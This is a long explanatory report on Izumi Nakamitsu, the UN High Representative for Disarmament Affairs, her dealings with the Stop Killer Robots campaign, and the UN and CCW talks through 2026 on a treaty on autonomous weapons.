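# Izumi Nakamitsu, civil society and the Stop Killer Robots campaign

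## Nakamitsu's office, the campaign and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese official, has been the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since 2017. She heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN's permanent staff that deals with arms control, and reports to the Secretary-General, António Guterres. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2013. They have not begun to negotiate a treaty, although most of the states in the talks want one.

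An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone is autonomous in this sense if an operator sends it towards a stretch of road and its software picks which truck to attack, but not if the operator steers it into a particular truck, however much software it carries. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners prefer "killer robots".

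### What a High Representative can and cannot do

Nakamitsu came to disarmament from refugee work and peacekeeping. She joined the UN in 1989, as The Japan Times (2017) reported when Guterres announced her appointment that March. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan High Representative for Disarmament Affairs* lists field postings with the refugee agency UNHCR in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq, and a place on Secretary-General Kofi Annan's UN reform team. She then spent some years outside the UN, at a democracy institute in Stockholm and as a professor of international relations in Tokyo. From 2008 she held senior posts in UN peacekeeping, and from 2014 she ran crisis response at the UN Development Programme.

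Nakamitsu took office on 1 May 2017 (Preskitt, 2017, *Nakamitsu Leads UN Disarmament Affairs*). In an early interview with UN News, *"Disarmament matters in times of crisis," stresses new High Representative*, she acknowledged that she was new to the field and planned to spend her first 100 days learning its technical side. She also said she was particularly interested in artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, which Guterres called "frontier issues". She wrote to Stop Killer Robots the same year.

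The title "High Representative" sounds grander than the job and came out of a bureaucratic fight. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and other security threats, the new Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, proposed in 2007 to put the UN's disarmament department under its political affairs department. Many governments and NGOs objected because they saw this as a demotion. Under the compromise, the department kept its staff and mandate but became an "office", and its head became the High Representative.

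The High Representative's job description is in an internal UN order from the following year, *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008). She advises the Secretary-General on arms control, represents him when needed, supplies analysis, and is the main point of contact on disarmament between the UN's staff and its member states. Her duties also include "appropriate advocacy work to advance the disarmament agenda", with civil society, the media, academics and foundations among her partners. Talking to campaigners or sharing a platform with them is therefore part of Nakamitsu's job. How far she may go is less clear, because it depends largely on what "appropriate" means.

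Staff in her office, UNODA, also organise and service the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the review conferences of disarmament treaties and various expert groups. They prepare documents and give procedural advice to the diplomats who chair the meetings.

The order does not give the High Representative a vote, the right to table a draft, or a seat among the negotiators, all of which belong to states. Nakamitsu can tell a conference that a treaty is urgent, but a government has to propose one, and she cannot overrule another government that objects. She also answers to the Secretary-General, and his statements are not necessarily hers. For example, the UN's target of finishing treaty negotiations by 2026 came from Guterres, who recommended it to states in 2023, according to the timeline in Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*.

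The negotiations under way when Nakamitsu arrived show more clearly what she can do in practice. In the spring of 2017, states were drafting a treaty in New York to prohibit nuclear weapons, without the nuclear powers. Nakamitsu promised the talks her full support, as Preskitt notes. She was much more guarded about the absent countries, telling UN News that each government decides for itself which negotiations to join and that the UN's staff had nothing to say about it. But she added that her staff had been advising the negotiators to write a treaty that the absentees could join later. She can give advice, but a delegation has to take it up, and that is probably about as close as a High Representative gets to shaping a text. The General Assembly had also already ordered those negotiations, so she was backing a decision that member states had made, whereas they have made no such decision on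 autonomous weapons.

The UN's *Office for Disarmament Affairs* leadership page still listed Nakamitsu as High Representative in May 2026, and no successor has been announced since. She has held the post for more than nine years, which is long for an under-secretary-general. The standard term at that rank is up to five years, with the possibility of extension, a UN spokesperson told Devex, a development aid news site.

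Nakamitsu's future after 31 December 2026, when Guterres's own term ends, is unknown, and neither she nor the UN appears to have made any public statement about her post. As of 4 December, the Security Council had held ten straw polls without settling on a new Secretary-General, and the UN had not indicated what would happen if none was chosen in time, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Al Majalla's *Deadlock in UN succession battle could leave a vacuum* gives some reason to expect change, since under-secretaries-general have no expectation of renewal and a new Secretary-General normally wants to pick a senior team. If there is no Secretary-General on 1 January, it is unclear who could renew her appointment.

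### Stop Killer Robots

Seven NGOs founded the campaign in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. They included Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and roboticists. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021, and a steering committee of twelve member organisations now leads it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Several of these organisations worked on earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, both of which ended in treaties.

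By its own count, the campaign has kept growing, from over 250 member organisations in late 2024 to over 300 now, in more than 75 countries. Genève internationale's *Stop Killer Robots*, an entry in a directory of international organisations in Geneva, gives a figure of more than 270 and notes that the campaign has been based in the city since January 2025. The member organisations range from Amnesty International, with its millions of members, to small national groups, so the total is a better guide to the campaign's geographical spread than to its political weight.

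Stop Killer Robots sets out its main legal argument in its *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for activists that it updated in February 2020. In the chapter on law, Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen of Harvard Law School start from two rules of war. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, and must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They argue that both rules require human judgement. To tell a combatant from a civilian, a soldier may have to interpret a tone of voice or a gesture. Applying the second rule means judging what a reasonable commander would have done in circumstances that no programmer could list in advance.

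Their other main argument is that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for unlawful harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A court cannot punish a machine. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to act, which is hard to show when the weapon did something unforeseeable. Programmers and manufacturers would probably avoid liability too.

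Better sensors and software could weaken the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians, because it is partly a claim about technology. But the argument about blame would still apply to a very accurate weapon, since it concerns the cases where the weapon makes a mistake.

In the 2020 handbook, Mary Wareham wrote for the campaign that its goal had always been to "preemptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons". Today the campaign seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons systems, so its goal changed some time after February 2020, though the exact date is hard to determine.

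A pre-emptive ban would outlaw all fully autonomous weapons before armies can field them. The newer demand is for a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In a declaration adopted in September 2023, for example, Caribbean governments called for a ban on weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable and can use force without meaningful human control, and on weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons, which could include systems that shoot down incoming missiles, would stay legal but regulated.

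Judging by Wareham's own figures, one attraction of the change seems to have been that more governments already supported the broader formula. In early 2020, 30 states supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but most of the states in the Geneva talks had already proposed negotiating a treaty to "prohibit or regulate" them. The campaign kept its standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. In 2020 Wareham had offered human control as the positive way of stating the case for a ban, and it also applies fairly easily to a two-tier treaty.

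### Geneva and New York

States first took up the subject in May 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council. Since 2014 the main talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The parties can add protocols to the CCW, each on a particular kind of weapon. In 1995 they added one that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, so a pre-emptive ban in this forum has a precedent.

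The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems does the detailed work. Any CCW party can take part, and despite the group's name, most participants are diplomats. The group discusses proposals and draft text for a possible instrument, but it cannot adopt a treaty or give itself a mandate to negotiate one. It reports to the parties, who meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every few years, which can decide to negotiate a new protocol.

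At each of these stages, a decision passes only if no party objects. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore object to a strong report from the experts and, if that fails, object again when the parties meet. An objection can also affect who hears the discussion. At the parties' annual meeting in November 2022, time for formal business ran out and the talks continued informally. According to Stop Killer Robots, Russia insisted that NGOs leave, and they eventually had to.

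The General Assembly in New York, by contrast, includes all 193 UN member states and can decide by vote. Its First Committee handles disarmament and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly for a second vote.

Suppose 100 states consider a proposal to open treaty negotiations. Ninety are in favour, four are against and six would rather abstain. In the General Assembly, the states vote and the proposal passes by 90 to 4, which would be enough even if a two-thirds majority were required. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, the chair asks whether any delegation objects. One of the four does, and the proposal fails, as it would have even if the other 99 states had been in favour. The six abstainers would not have stopped it, because consensus requires only that no state objects.

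If the chair in Geneva tries to rescue the meeting, the draft has to move towards the four opponents, because only a text that all of them will tolerate can pass. "Negotiate a treaty" becomes "consider possible measures", and the ninety have to choose between that and nothing. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the parties faced this sort of choice at the Review Conference in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

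On 1 November 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then approved it by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any one of those opponents that was also a party could have blocked the resolution there. The resolution stressed that the matter was urgent and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for a report, for which states, the Red Cross and civil society groups submitted their views, but it did not open negotiations. Some of the governments that voted for it might well be reluctant to accept a treaty, so the 164 votes do not show how many would support one.

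The Assembly can launch treaty negotiations as well as express concern. It launched the 2017 nuclear ban negotiations by resolution, and supporters of what is often called the General Assembly route would like it to do the same for autonomous weapons. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia, the other nuclear-armed states and many of their allies, including Nakamitsu's own country, stayed out of the nuclear talks. The CCW's main attraction is that the big military powers take part. Wareham conceded this in Stop Killer Robots' handbook, but argued that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW after talks there had failed, have reduced human suffering even without the signatures of all the major powers.

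## Nakamitsu on what civil society does for disarmament, and her dealings with it

Nakamitsu credits civil society with a part in two treaties that several big military powers have refused to join, the landmine ban of 1997 and the nuclear ban of 2017. She meets NGOs every year and tells them that they improve UN debates. On autonomous weapons, though, most of her known contact with campaigners has been through recorded videos or a deputy. She appears not to have commented publicly on Russia's attempts to limit what NGOs may say in the Geneva talks.

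### What she thinks NGOs are for

In late 2025 Nakamitsu was a guest on *Silent Killers*, the podcast of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the NGO coalition that pushed for the 1997 treaty. According to *Peace in progress*, a write-up of the episode by her office, UNODA, she spoke with optimism about civil society and recalled the movements, led by younger generations, behind both treaties. The only words of hers it quotes on this point are "positive changes that were really driven by younger people". The broader credit to civil society is her staff's paraphrase, though it probably reflects what she said, given whose podcast it was.

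Her staff are also the main source for what she says at her annual informal consultations with NGOs. According to UNODA (2022), she asked 12 organisations at the meeting on 24 October 2022 how civil society could do more to stigmatise nuclear weapons, prevent their spread and uphold the norm against using them. Her question is the clearest statement of the campaigning role she gives NGOs, which goes beyond getting a subject onto the UN's agenda. Stigmatising a weapon makes it shameful to own or use, which may restrain even governments that have not signed a treaty against it. In her *Opening Remarks at the Twenty-Second Meeting of States Parties* (2025), delivered on 1 December, she similarly praised the landmine treaty for entrenching a norm that stigmatises mines worldwide.

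She is less convinced by some of the methods. UNODA's *High Representative for Disarmament Affairs and civil society members meet* (2023) reports that on 26 October 2023 she told NGOs the classic "petition approach" might have worked for select campaigns in the past, but was unlikely to change much unless linked to a political or social movement. The remark was fairly pointed, since petitions were among the tools NGOs had discussed with her a year earlier.

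She also treats NGOs as a source of analysis. At the 2022 meeting she wanted their assessment of the risk that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear, and she repeated her "firm view" that broad participation can make crucial contributions to debates between governments. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), a think tank, co-hosted a similar exchange with academics and civil society groups on 14 May, probably in 2025. SAIIA's *UN Disarmament Chief Engages South African Civil Society and Academia* lists "the risks of sensitive technologies" among the subjects, but does not mention autonomous weapons by name. It says participants could suggest other perspectives for policymakers to consider.

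Of civil society's roles, she returns most often to youth engagement. On 14 September 2020 the UN's Youth Champions for Disarmament joined her online meeting with NGO advocates. Two of them, Barakat and Koç (2020), recalled in *Civil society leaders weigh disarmament strategies for a better world* a discussion of how to involve students and under-represented groups, and whether working methods from the pandemic could open UNODA's work to more of civil society. In 2023 she told NGOs that a new UN Youth Office would give young people a platform to influence policy.

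NGOs also bring survivors to testify, and they check whether states keep to the treaties they have joined. She mentions neither activity in any of these accounts. In her December 2025 speech, she says governments owe landmine survivors a stronger treaty, but she does not describe survivors as witnesses who helped to win one. These omissions may only reflect which of her remarks her staff wrote up.

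*Why Civil Society Still Matters in Disarmament*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, credits civil society with helping like-minded states negotiate the landmine and cluster munitions treaties without letting the need for consensus stop them. Nakamitsu talks about movements and young people but leaves out the decision to bypass the states that objected. Her omission is understandable, since her office serves those states too.

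### Three meetings on autonomous weapons

Stop Killer Robots held its first global meeting since the pandemic began in San José, Costa Rica, on 20–22 February 2023. On 23 February, the Costa Rican government and a local NGO, FUNPADEM, opened a conference nearby for Latin American and Caribbean governments. Kantack, a Harvard law student who attended the campaign's meeting, describes the two events as closely connected. The campaign invited Costa Rica's vice-minister to its closing session, and Costa Rica let NGOs make statements and sit on panels at the government conference.

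Nakamitsu addressed the governments on 23 February (UNODA, *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu addresses Regional Conference on Social and Humanitarian Impact*, 2023). In a projected video, she pointed out that nine years of attempts to agree on rules had failed (The Tico Times, *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, 2023). She also passed on a warning from Guterres about the humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns these weapons raise. Docherty and Wareham wrote in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that she reiterated the UN's firm desire for a binding treaty. More than 30 states then issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations.

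Nakamitsu and the campaigners supported the same conference, but the dates alone do not show that they organised anything together. Kantack names the vice-minister as a guest at the campaign's meeting and mentions representatives of other states, but does not mention Nakamitsu.

She played a similar part in the first African conference on the subject, which Sierra Leone hosted in Freetown on 17–18 April 2024 for the West African bloc ECOWAS. She contributed a video on the opening day, according to UNODA's *High Representative Nakamitsu's video remarks* (2024). Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British NGO, was there to speak on an expert panel about how a treaty could combine prohibitions with regulations, according to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*. The governments ended by calling for new binding rules of that kind, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed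 this call in *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*.

UN staff and the campaign worked together most visibly in New York on 12–13 May 2025, at the General Assembly's first consultations on autonomous weapons. The Assembly had ordered that these be open to the "full participation" of civil society, including scientists and industry (UNODA, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) counted officials from 96 countries. The campaign told the meeting that "every voice must be at the table" if states were to write an effective treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the consultations a turning point.

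Nakamitsu did not speak. Her deputy, Adedeji Ebo, welcomed the participants on her behalf and also gave closing remarks. She may have had another engagement, because UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) lists her as opening a conference on a nuclear-free Middle East under the same date.

Unusually, a campaigner helped present Guterres's report on autonomous weapons to governments. At the session on the report, René Holbach, a UNODA official, presented the main text and the views of states. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots then summarised the 29 submissions from everyone else, including the Red Cross, regional organisations, NGOs, scientists and companies. It is unclear who chose her to do this.

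Much of what Van Rooijen (2025) relayed in *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report* concerned matters outside the laws of war, which had dominated the talks in Geneva. Amnesty International, for instance, had argued that using autonomous weapons in policing would be inherently unlawful, because the rules on police use of force depend on nuanced human judgement. Scientists had warned that many algorithms are opaque and may behave in ways their designers did not foresee.

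Her summary was also advocacy. She reported that companies' views varied and that some wanted clearer standards. Yet she ended with a list of principles common to all these groups, including a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. That went further than the industry views she had just reported.

Researchers also had a substantial part in the consultations. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists among the speakers Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on law, two specialists from the UN's disarmament research institute on security and technology, and the academics Thompson Chengeta and Yi Zeng on ethics. The list is better evidence of how Nakamitsu's office works with researchers than of how she does. Her own recorded dealings with them are mostly general discussions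 like the one in South Africa.

### Who may speak in Geneva

NGOs have a weaker position in the CCW. Chapter 10 of its rules of procedure covers observers, including NGOs, the Red Cross, international organisations and states outside the treaty. The parties confirm the rules at the start of each meeting, normally in a minute or two. But confirmation needs consensus, so a state that dislikes how the chair applies Chapter 10 can hold up the whole meeting.

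Russia has done this repeatedly. It argues that Chapter 10 is vague and gives NGOs no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions, and that some observers have abused their place by making political accusations. Austria has answered that, under the text, observers are clearly meant to take an active part, and that a state can already raise a point of order if a speaker strays. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) is the fullest account of the dispute and covers both positions. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, an NGO project that follows UN disarmament meetings and openly sides with the observers.

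The CCW was once a good model for NGO participation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 11* (2022). Russia objected to NGOs' presence at the expert group's meeting in July 2022, four months before NGOs had to leave the annual meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022).

In November 2023 the parties argued for a full day without confirming the rules, then met informally. On the last day they kept observers out of the room while they settled the expert group's new mandate, the decision that mattered most to the campaign (Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). Moving to informal mode also affects the public. Stop Killer Robots complained that at one such meeting the livestream ended before any discussion of substance.

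A year later Russia set out exact terms. NGOs could attend and submit papers, but each could make only one informal statement, after states had finished every substantive item. Austria, Japan, Ukraine and the United States were among the states that refused these terms, and the parties again met informally. The United States defended NGOs' right to speak even though it opposed the treaty they were asking for.

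In 2026 Russia offered milder terms. On 7 September, at the committee preparing the Review Conference, its delegate agreed to confirm the rules on the understanding that NGOs would speak and submit papers only on matters they specialise in, without politics and without accusing any state party. Otherwise the confirmation would be "null and void". The delegate added that the arrangement set no precedent and was based on the technical nature of the meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Russia had attached much the same conditions to the expert group's session on 31 August.

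The Dutch chair of the expert group and the Swiss chair of the committee gave almost identical replies. Each took note of Russia's remarks and promised to use the powers the rules gave him "while upholding the rights of delegations". Neither accepted nor rejected the conditions. When no one objected, the meetings went ahead under the ordinary rules. The matching wording suggests a prepared text, which may have come from the UN staff in Nakamitsu's office who advise CCW chairs, though this is a guess.

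The formula let NGOs keep attending, but it also gave them a reason to avoid naming countries, even if no chair ever asks them to. If a campaigner told the meeting that a particular army had used a drone that picks its own targets, Russia could call this an accusation against a state party, declare the rules unconfirmed and reopen the argument, and the meeting would lose a day. Having to avoid such examples is a real disadvantage for a campaign whose case rests partly on how these weapons are already being used.

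The expert group's chair also consulted NGOs and other observers separately, including online in January 2026, when some observers asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people (Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). But Human Rights Watch had complained in 2024 about consultations that split observers from the parties. In a separate session, NGOs can't respond to governments that disagree with them.

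The September arrangement did not settle the dispute over observers' rights, which disrupted the opening of the Review Conference on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Nakamitsu came closest to the subject at her consultations with NGOs in October 2023, three weeks before the parties first failed to confirm the rules at their annual meeting. NGO engagement in formal disarmament processes was on the agenda, and she reiterated her support for "inclusive multilateralism" and described the difficulties that the UN, its members and civil society faced with it. UNODA did not mention Russia, the CCW or Chapter 10 in its account. Her 2022 remarks about the value of broad participation, made less than four weeks before the campaigners had to leave the room, were just as general.

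Nakamitsu's recorded messages to the two meetings in August and September 2026 do not mention civil society. UN staff played each video before the chair reached the rules of procedure, so Russia had not yet raised the issue at that meeting. She could have expected Russia to raise it, however, since it had been doing so for four years.

It is also not unusual for Nakamitsu to leave NGOs out of a speech. *The Disarmament Agenda* (2025), her keynote to a European Union conference in Brussels on 11 November 2025, does not mention them, even though their right to speak was not at issue there. Three weeks later, at the landmine meeting, she welcomed "civil society partners" and commended their support. She could have included a similar line in either of her two short Geneva messages, but did not. She may have wanted to avoid provoking Russia, or she may have kept the messages to the business that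 states had to finish. She passed up two public chances to back the NGOs, but this is poor evidence of what she thinks about their access, since any private advice to the chairs or to Russia would not appear in either transcript.

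## Where Nakamitsu and the campaigners agree and differ on a treaty

Nakamitsu and Stop Killer Robots both want governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though she began supporting one later than the campaign did. In 2017 she treated the need for a treaty as a question for states, and her later support seems to have followed Guterres's. Their main difference now is over scope. The campaign wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and Nakamitsu does not appear to have said publicly whether she does.

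### Her statements from 2017 to 2026

The campaign wrote to the UN in March 2017, and Nakamitsu replied on 22 May, three weeks after taking office. She wrote that the UN was following the development of autonomous weapons "with concern that technological developments may outpace normative deliberations". Stop Killer Robots' *Concern from the United Nations* (2017) also quotes her hope that states would make "meaningful progress toward a shared understanding" of how to protect the international community's core values. The quoted passages do not mention a treaty. She wrote on behalf of Guterres, so the letter is better evidence of the UN's position than of her own.

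On 7 June she spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva as Guterres's personal representative. She warned that autonomous weapons were likely to lower the threshold for using force, could strain the legal protection of civilians and would attract people with malicious intentions. She also pointed out that armed forces already had some autonomous weapons, including naval air defences that engage targets on their own.

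The two accounts of this speech differ slightly on the treaty, though in both Nakamitsu leaves the question to states. According to Stop Killer Robots, she said that states should decide how much human control is acceptable and "whether a specific international treaty or instrument is required" to maintain it. In the rough captions of *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that organised the event, she says only that states "will also discuss" these questions in the expert group that November.

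The moderator, Wendell Wallach, told Nakamitsu that many AI researchers wanted a ban and that there was considerable concern about whether states in the CCW had the will to act, then asked if she was optimistic. "I have to be an optimist doing this job," she replied, and she encouraged the researchers and companies in the room to press their own governments to act. She neither endorsed nor rejected a ban. On 29 June she met two of the campaign's representatives in New York, the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and Mary Wareham. According to the campaign, they discussed how autonomous weapons would transform warfare.

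A year into the job, Nakamitsu signed an opinion piece, XPRIZE's *Making Sure AI is Harnessed for Good*, that listed possible responses to military AI, from industry codes of conduct and formal transparency measures to "if necessary, legally binding instruments". She wanted each of them properly examined. The campaign, by contrast, told the expert group in April 2018 that states should commit that November to negotiating a new CCW protocol and could finish it by the end of 2019, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). By the campaign's count, 26 countries then supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

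Guterres went further before Nakamitsu did. By March 2019 he was calling for a ban, reported under headlines such as Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN*. Nakamitsu's known statements from the next few years are milder. Stop Killer Robots' *UN diplomacy* reports that when the General Assembly's disarmament committee opened in October 2020, she urged governments to ensure that "humans remain in control of weapons and the use of force". It does not report any call from her for a treaty.

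The earliest report of Nakamitsu supporting a treaty seems to be Docherty and Wareham's account of her video to the Costa Rica conference in February 2023. Their word "reiterated" suggests she was repeating an established position. Her tone became more urgent the following year. Her March 2024 message to the expert group became UNODA's *The time to act is now* (2024). In late April she spoke at a conference in Vienna with more than 1,000 participants, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). There seems to be no public record of her saying on either occasion which weapons a treaty should ban.

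Nakamitsu's current position is clearest in two video messages from 2026, recorded for meetings a week apart. On 31 August she asked the expert group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" and warned that the window for effective action was narrowing, but she did not ask for a treaty. The group's mandate was to draft these elements without prejudging the nature of the instrument, so the group could not decide whether the result would be binding. Its chair promised delegates that morning not to ask them to "overperform on the mandate", according to the UN transcript.

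Nakamitsu gave the committee preparing the Review Conference a stronger message on 7 September. She told it that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called the conference "the clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate a legally binding instrument. "I urge you to seize this opportunity," she added, according to the United Nations. This appeal was her own and is probably her most direct public support for a treaty. Her message was most likely stronger because of the audience, since only the Review Conference could open negotiations.

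UNODA does not appear to have published a text of either message, so the wording comes from automatic transcripts, which contain errors such as "laws" for "LAWS". The phrase about the clearest path is reliable because it matches the appeal the ICRC published.

There is little sign that Nakamitsu went further than Guterres on the treaty. But she reports to him, so her public statements would probably look much the same even if she had privately wanted a treaty sooner.

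### What the campaign wants in a treaty

In New York in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked for a treaty that would ensure meaningful human control over all weapons systems, ban those that target people or that people cannot properly control, and regulate the rest.

Under the campaign's treaty, an army could use a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them without asking an operator, if its operators understood how it would behave and kept enough control over where, when and for how long it searched. The army could not use a drone that searched for and attacked people carrying rifles in the same way, however accurate it was.

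The campaign's reason is partly moral. It argues that a machine senses a person as a collection of data points and cannot recognise a human being or respect human dignity. It calls this "digital dehumanisation". It also argues that the data behind these systems contain society's prejudices, so already marginalised people would suffer most. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, accepted that developers can reduce such bias but said they cannot eliminate it.

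Drones that target tanks are a difficult case for the moral argument, because they also kill the crews and do not recognise them as human beings either. They are less of a problem for the argument about bias, because they do not have to tell one kind of person from another.

The rules for the remaining weapons would be demanding too. States had drafted a provision on testing weapons in "realistic simulations". The campaign warned that such simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, which always respond the same way to the same input. It believes many of the more complex systems could never be under meaningful human control, so they would be banned.

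### Human control, legal force and language

Nakamitsu's 2020 appeal for humans to "remain in control" is close to the campaign's standard, though she did not define control. She did not mention control in either of her messages from August and September 2026, even though it was central to the draft before the expert group. That draft included oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the time, area, scale and type of target, and the ability to switch the weapon off. It also required that only a human could change the weapon's targets.

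She may have left human control out because delegations were still arguing over the wording. The day after her first message, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked them to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". In 2025, van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, had said that states were beginning to agree on a two-tier approach, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*. But they had not yet settled what an autonomous weapon is, or what a law requiring meaningful human control would look like. Nakamitsu and the campaign can easily agree on human control while it remains a general phrase.

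Nakamitsu and the campaign both want a legally binding instrument, but the campaign also seeks changes to individual clauses. The safeguards section of the March 2026 draft opened by saying that states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign asked the group to delete those words because they imply that the safeguards are not themselves legal obligations. If they are not, a state could skip a test or a training course without breaking the law. Nakamitsu has made no known comment on drafting in this detail.

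The campaign also wants the treaty to refer to human rights law, which applies to policing as well as war. Stop Killer Robots (2024) listed human rights among the critical issues missing from the draft that August. In 2018, Nakamitsu also asked how states could ensure that autonomous weapons complied with both humanitarian and human rights law. In 2026 she mentioned only humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. This may be because she was speaking at the CCW, which deals with weapons of war.

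The campaign's vocabulary is closer to Nakamitsu's than its name suggests. In formal UN meetings it refers to "autonomous weapons systems", which Stop Killer Robots' *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025) defines much as diplomats do, but without the word "lethal". The omission could matter because a treaty limited to lethal weapons might not cover those that wound people or destroy equipment. Nakamitsu generally uses the official term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems", and does not appear to have used "killer robots" in any public statement on a treaty.

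Guterres is less restrained than Nakamitsu and, at least in tone, closer to the campaign. He used "killer robots" himself in 2026, according to TechRadar's *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*. In *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". He asked the Review Conference in November 2026 to stop the spread of "these merciless weapons", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Nakamitsu's phrase in September 2026 was "effective international guardrails".

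### Weapons that target people

Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a treaty in October 2023 and again on 25 August 2026. Nakamitsu did not sign either appeal, but she cited the second in September, so the appeals are the closest thing to a statement of what she supports.

The first, ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, is the more detailed. Guterres and Spoljaric wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning. Read literally, the ban would be sweeping, because much modern target-recognition software relies on machine learning. For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, on the types of targets and on the scale of force. They also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.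 The restrictions in this two-tier approach closely resemble those that the campaign's members supported in the 2026 draft.

The appeal is ambiguous about weapons that target people. Guterres and Spoljaric called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross", and said that international law should prohibit machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement. But when they specified what to ban, they named only unpredictable weapons, and they proposed restricting the choice of targets. A government could therefore cite the appeal to support either banning the drone that looks for people with rifles or, if its effects were predictable, allowing it under strict limits.

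The joint appeal of August 2026 was more urgent and less specific. It warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and called for negotiations on "clear prohibitions and restrictions", but did not say which weapons should be prohibited and which restricted. *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted that the appeal stopped short of a blanket ban. The campaign now stops short of one too, but it differs from the appeal on a narrower point. It asks for an explicit ban on systems that target people, while the appeal condemns such targeting without saying that a treaty must ban it outright.

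The ICRC's own position is closer to the campaign's. *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), an ICRC statement to the expert group, called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons" as well as on unpredictable ones. The joint text omits the first prohibition, so it is weaker than the ICRC, one of its two sponsors, wants. Guterres may have preferred wording that more governments could accept, though neither he nor the ICRC seems to have explained the omission.

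Nakamitsu has left open whether a treaty should prohibit machines from deciding to take a human life. In 2017 she warned that no technical barrier prevented them from doing so, but did not say that a treaty should prohibit it. In 2026 she told the expert group that states had made progress on "potential prohibitions and restrictions", without saying what states should prohibit. On 7 September she cited the joint appeal's argument for the Review Conference but left out the moral red line.

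During the drafting in January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the first five paragraphs of the prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked for an added ban on systems that target people. By 1 September, Docherty was telling the expert group on behalf of Human Rights Watch that states should adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one". Docherty said the prohibitions should still extend to systems that target people, but that this change could "wait for negotiations".

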